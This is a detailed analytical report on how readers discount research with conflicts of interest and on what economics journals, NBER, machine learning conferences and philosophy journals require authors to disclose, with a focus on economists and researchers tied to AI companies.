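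Barrios and colleagues suggest that economists don't like to admit that close colleagues, and therefore they themselves, could be biased. Specialists may also know enough to judge a finding without relying on who wrote it. The groups were also small. About 70 respondents specialised in industrial organisation, and roughly a dozen of them would have seen the version with the $1 million consulting fee.

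### From lost trust to lost value

The trust reduction understates the damage from a conflict if readers were already suspicious. Readers who think many papers are conflicted will trust every paper a little less, even before reading its disclosure statement. The conflict discount is meant to correct for this by comparing a conflicted paper with one the reader knows has no conflicts.

Let P be a reader's trust in a result from a paper without a conflict, C their trust in the same result from a conflicted paper, and L the share of papers they expect to be conflicted. Let r be the trust reduction and D the conflict discount.

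1. Before the disclosure, the reader doesn't know which kind of paper it is, so their trust is an average, M = L × C + (1 − L) × P.
2. The disclosure lowers their trust from M to C, so r = 1 − C/M.
3. The discount compares C with P instead, so D = 1 − C/P.
4. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C/P = (1 − r)(1 − L) / (1 − L(1 − r)).
5. Subtracting this from 1 gives D = r / (1 − L(1 − r)).

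Disclosing a conflict reduced readers' trust in a paper by 28% on average. Barrios and colleagues estimated that 39% of papers were conflicted, so the discount relative to an unconflicted paper is 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or 39%. The two 39% figures match by coincidence. If a reader's trust in an unconflicted paper is 100, their trust in a conflicted one is 61. If they don't know whether a paper is conflicted, their trust starts at about 85, and disclosing a conflict lowers it to 61, a fall of 28%.

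For a company with a right to review, r is 0.52. With L at 0.214, the discount is 0.52 / (1 − 0.214 × 0.48), or 58%, which is the figure Barrios and colleagues report. But 21.4% is the share of papers that used gated data. Barrios and colleagues found an explicit right to review in only 4.5% of papers, and using that share for L gives a discount of 53%. Their table of discounts lists 23% for this conflict, and they don't explain why it differs from 58%.

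### How common conflicts are

To estimate L, Barrios and colleagues examined every paper published from 2019 to 2023 in the *American Economic Review* and the *RAND Journal of Economics*. For the *American Economic Review*, they read 1,280 disclosure statements, the papers' opening footnotes, and the notes that authors file with their data. For the *RAND Journal*, they had only the opening footnotes. They also checked records of federal appointments and political donations.

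| Potential conflict | *American Economic Review* (551 papers) | *RAND Journal* (164 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated data | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Job with an interested organisation | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| Explicit right to review | 4.5% | 0% |
| Grant from an interested party | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Consulting | 4.2% | 0% |
| Political appointment or large donations | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| At least one of these | 38.8% | 28.7% |

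The zeros for the *RAND Journal* may just mean that authors didn't mention these ties in a footnote. Conflicts were more common in empirical papers, at 45% in the *American Economic Review* and 57% in the *RAND Journal*.

The count depends on what qualifies as a conflict. Barrios and colleagues counted a Google grant for research on digital markets, but not a National Science Foundation grant. They left out commercial databases that anyone can buy, but included US Census Bureau data because the Bureau vets research topics. Many of the "conflicted" papers therefore had no connection with a company. Under these rules, an economist using OpenAI's confidential usage data would have a data conflict, while one who downloaded Anthropic's Economic Index wouldn't.

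Changes to this count greatly affected the results. In an October 2024 version of the paper, Barrios and colleagues used the same survey answers but classed 59% to 65% of recent *American Economic Review* papers as conflicted, partly because they counted confidential data more broadly.

| Conflict | Trust reduction | Discount, October 2024 | Discount, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 28% | 53% | 39% |
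| Research grant | 34% | 60% | 35% |
| Consulting fee | 40% | 66% | 41% |
| Proprietary data | 20% | 42% | 24% |
| Right to review | 52% | 75% | 58% |

In the earlier version, a conflicted paper was worth less than half as much as an unconflicted one. In the version from six months later, it was worth 61% as much. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest, and co-author Singh's website still lists it as a working paper.

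The discounts for particular conflicts fell further than the average because the new version calculates them differently. For grants, it sets L at 4%, the share of papers with a conflicted grant, while the 39% average uses the share with any conflict, so the two discounts are not comparable. If L were the share with any conflict, the discount for grants would be 46%.

The formula requires the share of papers that readers expected to be conflicted, but the survey never asked respondents for it, so it isn't obvious which share to use. Members of the public are unlikely to know how often papers in the *American Economic Review* use gated data. Respondents also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, so they may have expected one in nearly every scenario. If they expected conflicts in 90% of scenarios, the same answers would imply an average discount of 80%. If they expected none,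 the discount would be 28%, the same as the trust reduction. An article in ProMarket accepted the logic of the measure but said its assumptions "could use a re-think", and called L one of the central ones.

Barrios and colleagues want literature reviews, courts and promotion committees to discount conflicted papers systematically. They call their figures an initial benchmark and say more work is needed. The estimates changed so much between versions that a promotion committee would have little justification for discounting a company-funded paper by exactly 35%.

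### A test using central-bank research

Barrios and colleagues also asked how far a perfectly rational reader's trust should fall. They used the research on quantitative easing, in which central-bank economists reported larger effects than academics did. They assumed that:

- the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy works;
- a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level);
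- bias turns half of the negative results in conflicted studies into positive ones;
- 60% of studies are conflicted.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible effects, 500 are real. Unbiased studies correctly report 400 of the real effects and wrongly report 25 of the others, so 94% of the reported effects (400 of 425) are real.

Conflicted studies would report those 425 effects, plus half of the 100 real effects that unbiased studies miss and half of the 475 non-existent effects that unbiased studies reject. Of the 712.5 effects reported in total, 450 (63%) would be real.

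A reader who doesn't know who wrote a study should therefore start with about 76% trust in it, the average of 63% and 94% weighted by how common each type of study is. If they learn that a central banker wrote it, their trust should drop to 63%, a relative reduction of about 16%.

Barrios and colleagues compare this with the scenario in which the author of a merger study had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, with no mention of pay. They say trust fell by 14.5%, close to the rational answer. But they put the fall at 8% elsewhere in the paper and at 10.7% in the October 2024 version, so it is unclear how close the match is.

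The figure for bias has a bigger problem. Barrios and colleagues set it at 0.5 because all the central-bank papers reported a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. But with bias of 0.5, their model implies that only 71% of conflicted papers would report an effect. Bias would have to be 1 for all of them to report one. Readers learn nothing from a study that reports an effect whether or not one exists, so their trust should return to the original 50%, and the trust reduction would be 26% instead of 16%. On that basis, survey respondents reacted too little to the Justice Department witness.

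The word "value" can mislead here. Barrios and colleagues say a paper's value is its ability to change people's beliefs, but they calculate it by dividing the reader's belief after reading the paper by their belief before, so a paper that changed nobody's mind would still have a value of 1. In this example the conflict discount is 33%, because the reader's belief after the conflicted paper (63%) is about a third lower than after the unbiased one (94%). But the unbiased paper raises the reader's belief by 44 percentage points and the conflicted one by only 13, so measured by the change in belief, the conflicted paper has lost 70% of its value.

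### Whether people do what they say

Respondents described how a disclosure would affect their trust, and Barrios and colleagues chose percentages to represent the answers. They counted "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% reduction and "seriously undermines my trust" as 50%. They also had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, do the conversion, which produced 50% and 75%. A group split evenly between the two answers would have an average trust reduction of 35% on the paper's scale and 62.5% on the model's. The choice of scale has little effect on how the conflicts rank, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

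They also had GPT-4 Omni answer the survey, and its answers were similar to the economists'. This is weak support, because the model's answers may reflect what people usually say about conflicts of interest rather than how they behave.

The scenarios may also exaggerate the effect of a disclosure. Respondents knew little about each paper beyond its main finding, so the conflict was much of the information they had. Someone reading a real paper also sees its data, methods and robustness checks. Research Professional News' *Call for overhaul of conflict of interest data* describes an experiment by Leslie John of Harvard and colleagues, who studied more than 800 reviewers and gave a randomly chosen group of them the authors' conflict disclosures along with the manuscripts. The disclosures did not seem to change the reviewers' ratings of quality. Either reading the whole manuscript made the conflict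 less important to them, or they didn't take the disclosures seriously enough.

Barrios and colleagues looked for a discount in economists' own behaviour by comparing citations to conflicted and unconflicted papers.

| Papers | Average citations, conflicted | Average citations, not conflicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *American Economic Review*, empirical | 209 | 186 |
| *American Economic Review*, theory | 95 | 146 |
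| *RAND Journal*, empirical | 43 | 41 |
| *RAND Journal*, theory | 57 | 27 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Barrios and colleagues suggest that disclosure may not affect how economists use published work, or that editors may be good at keeping out biased papers. A third possibility is that conflicted papers are better in other ways. A paper with exclusive company data may answer a question that no other paper can, and economists may cite it often while believing it a little less. The comparison didn't adjust for quality, so it can't rule this out.

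### Evidence from medicine

*Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles whose authors disclosed ties to industry, mostly drug companies, had more than two and a half times as many citations as the rest. Differences in the authors' standing and the type of study explained much of the gap, but original research with industry ties still had 31% more citations after adjusting for such differences. Drug companies apparently choose researchers whose work would be widely cited anyway, which can hide any discount that readers apply.

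To get around this, Leuz and colleagues studied a University of Chicago programme that recommends new research to family doctors. Experts first nominate promising articles, which removes most of the weak ones, and then decide which to recommend. Of 448 articles nominated between 2007 and 2012, almost half had at least one author with an industry tie. These were about 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to be recommended than articles without ties. When every author had a tie, the gap was as large as 16 points.

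Barrios and colleagues compare these figures directly with their 39% discount and conclude that medical experts reacted less than their survey would suggest. But the programme recommended only 29% of the articles, so a fall of 7 to 16 percentage points means that a conflict cut an article's chances of being recommended by roughly a quarter to a half, which is much closer to the survey results. The comparison is still rough, because a small loss of trust could change a close decision.

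The result for articles with any conflicted author was also only marginally significant, though it was clearer when all the authors had ties. Leuz and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have passed over articles with industry ties for other reasons. For example, a trial of an expensive new drug might be sound but of little immediate use to a family doctor.

Their other test compared citations to the same articles before and after a disclosure. Leading medical journals tightened their rules around 2001, and some authors then disclosed industry ties for the first time. Citations to those authors' earlier articles fell by up to 7% compared with similar articles by authors who disclosed no ties. The fall was about 15% for review articles, which summarise other people's research and leave more room for judgement, and about 5% for other articles. These may be underestimates, because readers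 had to connect a disclosure in one article with the same author's earlier work.

The drop in citations was almost entirely among less prominent researchers. Citations fell by about 12% for authors who had never held a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, with no detectable drop for those who had. If economists behave similarly, a famous professor would lose little by working with Anthropic or Google, while a recent graduate with the same tie could lose much more.

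### Applying the results to AI companies

None of the nine scenarios concerned an AI company. The closest in economics was probably the ride-sharing study, which involved a technology firm with exclusive data and a stake in regulation. Readers may trust OpenAI or Google more than a ride-sharing company, or less, and their opinions may have changed since 2023.

Their reaction would also depend on what they already believed. In every scenario, people who initially doubted the finding tended to lose more trust when they learned of a conflict. Someone who expects AI to destroy office jobs might therefore dismiss Google's July report because Google employees wrote it, while someone who doesn't might hardly discount it.

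In the scenario closest to AI safety research, one of the two science scenarios, a testing company checks a house for toxic substances after an industrial accident and declares it safe. The respondent then learns that the company responsible for the accident hired the testers. An AI company creates much the same conflict when it pays an outside firm to test its model. METR and Transluce take no such payment but still depend on the companies for access, and neither science scenario tested the effect of access alone.

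A new survey could directly test how much readers discount conflicted papers. It could describe the same study of ChatGPT to everyone and randomly vary whether they are told that OpenAI paid for it, supplied the data or could remove findings.

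## What economics journals make authors disclose

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In economics, they usually depend on the author to disclose it under the rules of a journal or working-paper series. Almost all the major journals now have such rules, though most adopted them after 2011. A researcher with several ties to an AI company can follow these rules exactly and still leave out facts that many readers would want.

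### How the rules arose

The *Review of Financial Studies* began requiring authors to disclose conflicts in 2006. According to Barrios and colleagues, no other leading economics journal did so until 2012, although about 90% of leading medical journals already had a policy by 2006.

Pressure on the rest of the profession grew after the 2008 financial crisis. The documentary *Inside Job* (2010) showed that prominent economists who advised on financial policy hadn't told the public about their lucrative ties to financial firms. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* (Conlow, 2024) describes how the Icelandic Chamber of Commerce paid Frederic Mishkin of Columbia Business School $124,000 to co-write a 2006 report on the country's banks. He and his co-author judged a financial meltdown very unlikely, but Iceland's financial system collapsed two years later.

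Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012), in *Dangerous interconnectedness*, checked the private affiliations of 19 well-known academic economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms. About 15 of them (nearly 80%) had worked with private financial institutions. According to Conlow, they overwhelmingly failed to mention this in their articles, interviews and testimony. A sample of 19 eminent economists is too small and unrepresentative to show how common the problem was among economists generally, but these were the people legislators and journalists were most likely to consult.

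In January 2011 Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth circulated a letter, signed by almost 300 economists, asking the American Economic Association (AEA) to adopt an ethics code. *The Secret Life of Economists*, an article in *In These Times*, reported that the AEA had no such code and only limited disclosure rules for its journal, and that it announced a committee on the subject that month but kept the members' names secret. The letter proposed that economists "avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of conflict" as well as disclose them, according to Kwak's *Disclosure Rules for Economists*.

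The AEA took up only the part about disclosure. On 5 January 2012, its executive committee adopted extensions to its existing principles, which apply to the *American Economic Review* and the association's other journals (American Economic Association, 2012). Inside Higher Ed described the change as a response to criticism that some economists were too close to business or government. In Fortune's *For economists, new disclosures, same problems* (2012), George DeMartino, who writes on economists' ethics, objected that disclosing a conflict doesn't avoid it.

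The new rules wouldn't have covered the Iceland report, because Mishkin wrote it for a chamber of commerce, not a journal. The AEA urges economists to follow the same principles in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony to legislators, but it can't enforce this.

### The American Economic Association's rules

The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* first requires authors to name whoever funded the research in the paper, however small the amount, or to state that nobody did. Conlow objects that a $10,000 threshold elsewhere in the policy lets authors leave smaller payments undisclosed. She is right about consulting fees, but authors still have to report a $500 grant for the paper itself.

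Each author has to name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years, even if none of it paid for this paper. An interested party is any person or organisation with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Foundations count as well as companies, so an economist with a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, would have to disclose the grant in a paper on AI regulation. Authors don't have to state how much they received.

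The AEA also requires authors to disclose in-kind support, such as access to data. An author who has signed a nondisclosure agreement must disclose the agreement and as much else as it permits.

Authors must also list any position, paid or unpaid, as an officer, director or board member of an organisation whose goals, policy positions or finances relate to the article. This rule doesn't obviously cover unpaid advisers. Anton Korinek, for example, took no pay for serving on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so a literal reader could conclude that neither the money rule nor the positions rule applied to him. Anthropic had announced his membership publicly, but readers of his papers might not have seen the announcement.

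The same duties extend to an author's partner and close relatives. In one of the American Economic Association's *Disclosure Examples*, an author who studies high-frequency trading is married to a hedge fund manager. The author has to disclose the marriage only if the fund trades that way and could gain from the findings. By the same reasoning, an economist married to an OpenAI engineer would have to disclose the marriage in a paper about ChatGPT and jobs, but not in one about fisheries.

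Finally, each author must disclose whether another party had the right to review the paper before it circulated, even if the data owner only wants to check for confidential information. But authors don't have to give the reason for the review or say what changes the reviewer requested. They can therefore disclose a privacy check and a veto in the same words, even though the survey by Barrios and colleagues found that a veto badly damages trust.

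The AEA doesn't require authors to disclose their religious or other personal beliefs, because its policy concerns possible financial or material gain, although a funder's ideology does count. An economist who has argued for ten years that AI will destroy office jobs doesn't have to mention this in a new paper that finds it happening, though anyone can look up the earlier work.

The policy is also weak on shares. It doesn't list them, and in its examples the AEA only encourages authors to disclose directly held shares worth more than $10,000. It also only encourages an author to mention a job that ended ten years ago. For doubtful cases, it suggests asking whether the author, their institution or a reasonable person would be embarrassed if a journalist or colleague later discovered the tie. This test would settle most of the cases that the formal rules miss, if authors are honest with themselves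 about what would embarrass them.

The AEA states that every author must supply a disclosure statement with the manuscript, and it sets penalties for leaving out relevant information. Conlow questions whether the rules are compulsory because the AEA also writes that submissions "should" conform to them, but this reading puts too much weight on one word.

### Other journals and working papers

NBER's rules matter at least as much as any journal's, because its working papers usually come out before the journal versions. NBER (2020) requires each paper to begin with a note acknowledging its funding. Authors must also disclose employment, consulting and ownership ties to firms that the research might substantially affect, so the policy covers share ownership more directly than the AEA's does.

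NBER suggests a threshold of $10,000 a year, whereas the AEA's threshold is a total of $10,000 over three years. An economist who earned $4,000 a year from Google for three years would have received $12,000. She would have to name Google in an AEA journal, but under NBER's guideline she could leave it out.

| Rules | Ties that authors disclose | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AEA journals | Support from anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake | $10,000 in total over three years |
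| NBER working papers | Jobs, consulting and ownership in firms the research might affect | A suggested $10,000 a year, for ties active in the past three years |
| Western Economic Association journals | Much the same as the AEA's | $10,000 in total over three years |
| *Journal of Accounting Research* | Any interest that readers might think affects objectivity, including speaking fees and shares | None in its general rule |

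The *Disclosure Policy* of the Western Economic Association, which publishes *Economic Inquiry*, closely follows the AEA's wording but states that submissions "must" conform. It also urges economists to apply the principles to working papers and conference talks, which aren't on the AEA's list.

Conlow cites the *Journal of Accounting Research* as a model because it tells authors to "err on the side of full disclosure". Its broad rule would cover an unpaid adviser to Anthropic. It also leaves more to authors' judgement, since they have to guess which relationships a reader might think important, and honest authors could guess differently.

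Barrios and colleagues report that the *RAND Journal of Economics* explicitly does not consider conflicts of interest when deciding what to publish. This protects a sound paper from an editor who dislikes its sponsor. But the journal has no separate disclosure statements like the AEA's, so readers see only what authors disclose in the opening footnote.

NBER also collects reports on researchers' financial interests. It can use them to manage conflicts, but readers don't see them and so can't use them to decide how far to trust a working paper. NBER's *Research Conduct and Conflicts of Interest* sets out the separate policy behind these reports, which NBER adopted to comply with US health-research rules. NBER (2025) excludes income from lectures at government agencies and American universities, as well as holdings in diversified funds that the researcher doesn't control. It doesn't exclude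 income from lectures at companies, so a fee for speaking at Microsoft could still count.

### An economist with seven ties to one company

Suppose an AI company gives an economist $25,000 to study whether its chatbot reduces hiring, plus $7,500 a month for six months for an assistant and $5,000 in credits for using its model. This support is worth $75,000, not counting any salary or the confidential data she gets on the company's customers. The contract for the data lets the company review her paper. She works one day a week on the company's economics team and hopes for a full-time job there. These terms resemble those that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered economists.

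| Her tie to the company | What the AEA's rules require | What she can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 grant | Naming the company as a funder | The amount |
| Assistant, costing $45,000 | Naming the company as a funder | The fact that it paid for an assistant |
| $5,000 in credits | Probably nothing more, since she has already named the company | The credits |
| Confidential data | Reporting that the company supplied data, and any nondisclosure agreement | Which records it refused to supply |
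| Company's right to review | Disclosing the right, even if it covers only privacy | The changes the company asked for |
| Part-time post | Naming the company if it has paid her $10,000 or more | Possibly the post itself |
| Hope of a full-time job | Nothing | The hope |

She could probably satisfy the AEA with one sentence: "The author received funding and confidential data from the company, which had the right to review this paper." If her contract had a nondisclosure clause, she would have to add that. The statement would be true, but readers wouldn't learn from it that she works for the company. To be more open, she could state the value of the support, describe her job, explain the grounds for review and list the changes the company requested.

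Barrios and colleagues found in their survey that the size of a payment made little difference to trust, so the missing dollar amount may matter least. The missing details about her job and the company's power over the paper would probably change readers' opinions more.

The credits would be harder to classify if they were her only tie. The AEA requires authors to name every source of "financial support" for a paper, whatever the amount, but it mentions in-kind support only in the rule with the $10,000 threshold. An economist who ran an entire experiment on $5,000 of free credits could therefore argue that she had nothing to disclose. Mentioning the credits is safer, and the AEA advises disclosure in borderline cases.

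Access to confidential data is also hard to compare with the $10,000 threshold, because nobody sells the records and they have no market price. The AEA's examples suggest that authors should disclose such access anyway. In one, an economist obtained a company's data while working as its consultant four years earlier. The consulting ended outside the three-year limit, but the economist still has to report it because the data count as compensation for the current paper.

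The AEA and NBER treat her part-time post differently. She isn't an officer, director or board member, so the AEA's rule on positions doesn't apply, and her salary is covered only as money from an interested party. NBER explicitly lists employment. If the post is unpaid, it is unclear under both sets of rules whether she must disclose it, although she would surely fail the embarrassment test if a journalist found her name on the company's staff page.

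No rule covers her hope of a job. Such a rule would be hard to write, because half the doctoral students in a department might have to declare that they want to work at Anthropic. A formal application or a signed offer is easier to define and check. The AEA mentions neither, so an economist could accept a job at an AI company the week before submitting a paper about it and have only the embarrassment test to decide whether to disclose it.

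If she wrote an unfunded paper on AI regulation two years later, she would still have to name the company, because its money would fall within the three-year limit. After four years she wouldn't, unless she was still using its data or had received more support. If she wrote about school meals within the three years, she could leave the company out, because it would have no stake in the result.

The AEA's rules also take effect only when she submits the paper to one of its journals. She could post a draft on her own website and discuss it with reporters months earlier without telling anyone about the company. If NBER released the draft, NBER's rules would apply from that point.

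### What real disclosures look like

NBER's working papers about Uber show how authors describe ties to a technology company that also supplied expertise or data. Papers on AI in the same series come under the same policy. Conlow quotes several of the statements:

- In a paper on Uber's drivers, Jonathan Hall disclosed that he was an employee and shareholder of Uber before, during and after the writing. His co-author, Alan Krueger, disclosed that he had worked as a consultant to Uber in December 2014 and January 2015, when they wrote the first draft.
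- In a paper on the value of flexible work, two of the four authors reported no material ties. A third was an Uber employee, and the fourth, a former employee, still held stock options.
- In a paper on how much Uber benefits consumers, a note told readers that at least one author had a financial relationship of potential relevance and gave a web address. There, readers could learn that Hall worked for Uber and that Peter Cohen had moved from contractor to full-time employee during the project.

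Conlow argues that these disclosures played down the authors' ties, and she reports that early versions of the consumer-benefits paper had no disclosures. The first two statements are fairly informative. A reader of the drivers paper learns that one author owned shares in the company and the other had been on its payroll. The third is less helpful, because many readers of the paper will never visit the web page. All the statements she quotes omit the sums involved and whether Uber could review the paper.

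A disclosed tie doesn't settle whether a paper is right. Conlow repeats criticism that the drivers paper overstated earnings by not subtracting drivers' expenses, which readers could check regardless of who paid the authors. She also notes that Luigi Zingales, a frequent critic of company influence on economists, called the flexible-work paper "very well executed" and its results credible.

AEA disclosures can be harder to reach. Conlow writes that a reader has to type in a web address, download a compressed folder, open it and then open the document inside. Every article in the December 2022 issue of the *American Economic Review* had such a folder, and most contained a standard sentence reporting nothing relevant. She asks why authors with something to report couldn't put it in a footnote. This is a good question, since a footnote would add almost no work for the journal.

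According to Barrios and colleagues, the statements also tend to omit the terms on which authors got their data. Sometimes authors can't disclose the terms because they don't know them. Agreements between universities and data owners are often confidential, even from researchers at the university who use the data.

### Enforcement

The AEA's written policy allows serious penalties. If authors fail to disclose something relevant when they submit an article, the journal may withdraw its acceptance. If the omission is discovered after publication, the journal may post a notice that they violated the policy. Violations are reported to the executive committee, which decides on any further action.

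Barrios and colleagues write that journals rarely punish nondisclosure and that the few punishments get little publicity. They suspect this is the main reason economists don't trust one another's disclosure statements. They surveyed economists, asking whether each had disclosed adequately in the past and whether academic economists in general do.

| Answer | Own disclosures | Economists in general |
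| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 78% | 2% |
| Mostly | 17% | 43% |
| Sometimes, occasionally or no | 5% | 44% |
| Don't know | Not an option | 10% |

The contrast between 78% and 2% exaggerates the distrust, because a question about a whole profession almost invites the answer "mostly". Someone who believed that nine in ten economists disclosed everything would be right to choose it, and so would someone who took all of the 78% at their word. A fairer comparison combines "yes" and "mostly", which gives 95% for respondents' own disclosures and 45% for everyone else's. That gap is still large, and it suggests that many economists judge either themselves too kindly or their colleagues too harshly.

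This distrust harms researchers who have no conflicts. An economist whose data provider gave up its right to review can say so in the paper. But the statement helps only if readers believe it, and they have less reason to if authors can omit a conflict without consequence.

Journals can't easily discover what an author leaves out, since a consulting fee may appear only in private bank records, but they could at least check public sources. Conlow describes an economist who both edits and writes for a journal of the Agricultural and Applied Economics Association, which adopted a version of the AEA's policy. His university web page lists extensive consulting for food companies including Walmart and Kroger, but she found no mention of it in several of his articles in the journal. The work may have been too old or too remote from those articles to require disclosure, but an editor could have asked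 him whether it was.

The Wall Street Journal reported the best-known recent case in *The Hidden Life of Google’s Secret Weapon*, a 2024 investigation by Brody Mullins. It concerned Joshua Wright, an economist and law professor at George Mason University who had served on the Federal Trade Commission. The newspaper reported that Wright used research papers and blogs to defend technology companies against competition regulators, and that in 2023 Google gave him a six-month, $430,000 contract to publish articles and academic work opposing limits on online platforms' legal protections.

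Barrios and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that some authors deliberately left their conflicts out of many articles to keep their research credible and continue influencing policymakers. The investigation is good evidence of how an author can get around disclosure rules, but it mainly follows one man, so it can't show how many others do the same. Stricter AEA rules would have had limited effect on writing in blogs and law journals, which the AEA doesn't control.

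Undisclosed ties can have consequences outside universities. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, Kanter, who then led competition enforcement at the Justice Department, described a US appeals court that cited an economic study without knowing that the defendants had paid the professor who wrote it. He said that the paper had no disclosure and that some courts now treat the decision as binding precedent in unrelated cases. His account is hard to check because he didn't name the case or the professor.

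### Whether economists need professional ethics rules

Conlow thinks better journal policies won't be enough. She argues that lawyers and doctors face professional sanctions for breaking ethical rules, while economists who influence laws and court decisions face almost none. In her 2024 article, she wrote that economics had no code of ethics. In a later summary for *ProMarket*, she acknowledged that the AEA had added one in the late 2010s, but called for a more comprehensive code with meaningful enforcement.

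She also wants economists to disclose their company work in interviews, opinion articles and testimony. This is probably her most useful proposal for AI. An economist on leave at Google or Anthropic may reach more people in one television interview than in a decade of journal articles. A presenter who introduces them only as a Stanford or Chicago professor leaves out the company tie, which is what viewers would most want to know.

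Other parts of her plan are harder to defend. She proposes that journals use distinctive formatting to mark papers by company employees as "subjective and biased". But a conflict of interest doesn't make a paper wrong, and a careful paper by an OpenAI economist would get the same label as a careless one. She also suggests that state legislatures impose ethical requirements on economists, as they do on doctors. But states can enforce those requirements on doctors by taking away their licences, and nobody needs a licence to publish a forecast about AI and jobs. A state would first have to decide who counts as an economist, and could end up restricting who may take part in a political debate.

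*The Social Responsibility of Economists*, which the Mercatus Center hosts, makes the more basic objection that economists owe society nothing beyond advancing their careers within the scientific community. It argues that good rules for open criticism matter more than good people, that a code of conduct would be ineffective, and that the real source of corruption is the state's influence over the discipline, not companies' influence.

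The claim about the state fits some of the evidence, because central-bank economists have reported larger benefits from their employers' policies than academics have. But it doesn't show that company money is harmless, and a disclosure rule would cover both kinds of employer. The argument about careers even supports stricter enforcement by journals. If economists respond mainly to what helps them advance, a vague code is unlikely to deter them, but they would care a great deal about losing an acceptance at the *American Economic Review*, a penalty the AEA can already impose.

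## Rules at AI conferences, philosophy journals and universities

Researchers present most technical AI safety work at machine learning conferences, post it on preprint servers or publish it on company websites. These outlets have looser rules on funding than economics journals, or none.

### What machine learning conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS has the most explicit disclosure rule of the three best-known conferences. Since 2020 it has required researchers whose papers are accepted to declare the funding that supported the work and any competing interests, meaning related financial activities outside the work. A Berkeley professor who wrote a safety paper with a Google grant would declare the grant as funding and any consulting fees from Google as a competing interest.

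ICML and ICLR have relied more on custom. ICML's paper template lists corporate sponsors among those whom authors typically thank in the acknowledgements, which the final version should usually include. ICLR's template also puts funders in the acknowledgements, and under its code of ethics researchers should be open about real or perceived conflicts of interest. Neither template has had a separate section for competing interests, so a professor could acknowledge a grant from Google without mentioning consulting work.

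Computing credits are easy to miss under any of these rules. NeurIPS authors complete a checklist that covers how much computing their experiments needed, so that others can repeat them, but not who paid for the computing.

The conferences review papers anonymously, so authors leave their names and funding out of the version that reviewers read. This protects unknown students from snobbery and company researchers from hostile reviewers, but reviewers then recommend papers without knowing who funded them. That may matter less than expected, since Leslie John and colleagues found that conflict disclosures did not appear to change reviewers' ratings of manuscripts.

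### Reviewers and sponsors

Many reviewers at AI conferences work for AI companies. The conferences ask reviewers to list their recent employers and collaborators, and use software to avoid sending them papers by people from the same organisations.

But these checks detect only ties between the reviewer and the authors, not the reviewer's stake in the result. Suppose a Stanford team finds that Google's Gemini gives dangerous medical advice. The software would allow a Google employee who has never worked with the team to review the paper. The same employee could also review a paper from OpenAI, a direct competitor. Reviewers can report such conflicts themselves, and the other reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the decision, limit the damage one biased reviewer can do.

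Conferences would lose much of their expertise if they excluded company employees altogether. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding* cites work by Birhane and colleagues, who found that nearly 80% of the highly cited papers they examined from leading machine learning conferences in 2018 and 2019 had corporate ties, through an author's job or funding.

Companies also help pay for the conferences. The Princeton article listed the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten organisations that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. The only frequent non-corporate sponsor was the US National Science Foundation, which typically gave $15,000 to $25,000.

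The largest sponsors often gave more than $50,000. In return, they received benefits such as private meeting rooms, the chance to sponsor student grants and prizes, and access to databases of attendees who wanted jobs. A company that gave at least $50,000 to the 2021 Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems would have received 34 benefits, none of which gave it a say over which papers the conference accepted.

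Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who has helped run such conferences, objected in a comment that the article had no evidence of companies controlling research. At the conferences he knew, registration fees covered all the core costs, and sponsors mostly paid for extras such as student travel grants. He also suggested that academics might instead be setting the companies' research agendas, because companies had hired so many professors.

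Dietterich's point about costs is a good argument against the word "controls" in the article's title, because sponsors can't easily threaten a conference that can survive without them. They more plausibly gain influence through access to students. A doctoral student whose travel Microsoft pays for, and who meets its recruiters at the conference, has one more reason to choose a topic that Microsoft likes. Another commenter noted that this recruitment also helps students, since most people with computer science doctorates don't get academic jobs.

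The article states that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding, but that figure matches Abdalla and Abdalla's widest measure for four elite universities, not the whole field.

### Preprints and company websites

Even these rules don't apply to a safety paper that is never submitted to a conference. The preprint server arXiv has moderators who check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but it doesn't require authors to state their funding or competing interests. Other researchers may cite the preprint for years.

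When a company publishes research on its own website, readers know whose interests are involved, but they may not learn whether an outside co-author was paid, which results the company held back, or whether anyone independent checked the work. If a university co-author later submits the paper to NeurIPS, most readers will have seen the findings before the funding statement appears.

Research published outside a conference can disclose as much as a conference paper. METR published its November reports about Anthropic on its own website and explained Anthropic's redactions more fully than any conference would have required.

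### The philosophers' open letter

Philosophers write a good deal about AI ethics but until recently had little reason to think about corporate money. In July 2026, Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, and Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, released an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. About 170 people had signed it by 6 July, when Callender and O'Connor made their case in a blog post (O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*).

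They argue that norms for disclosing conflicts are "basically non-existent" in philosophy, even though foundations such as Templeton, Mellon and Open Philanthropy had funded the subject for years. Technology companies now support it through laboratories, centres, fellowships and consulting. O'Connor says industry connections have grown in the last five years, in an article in *Science* quoted by UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

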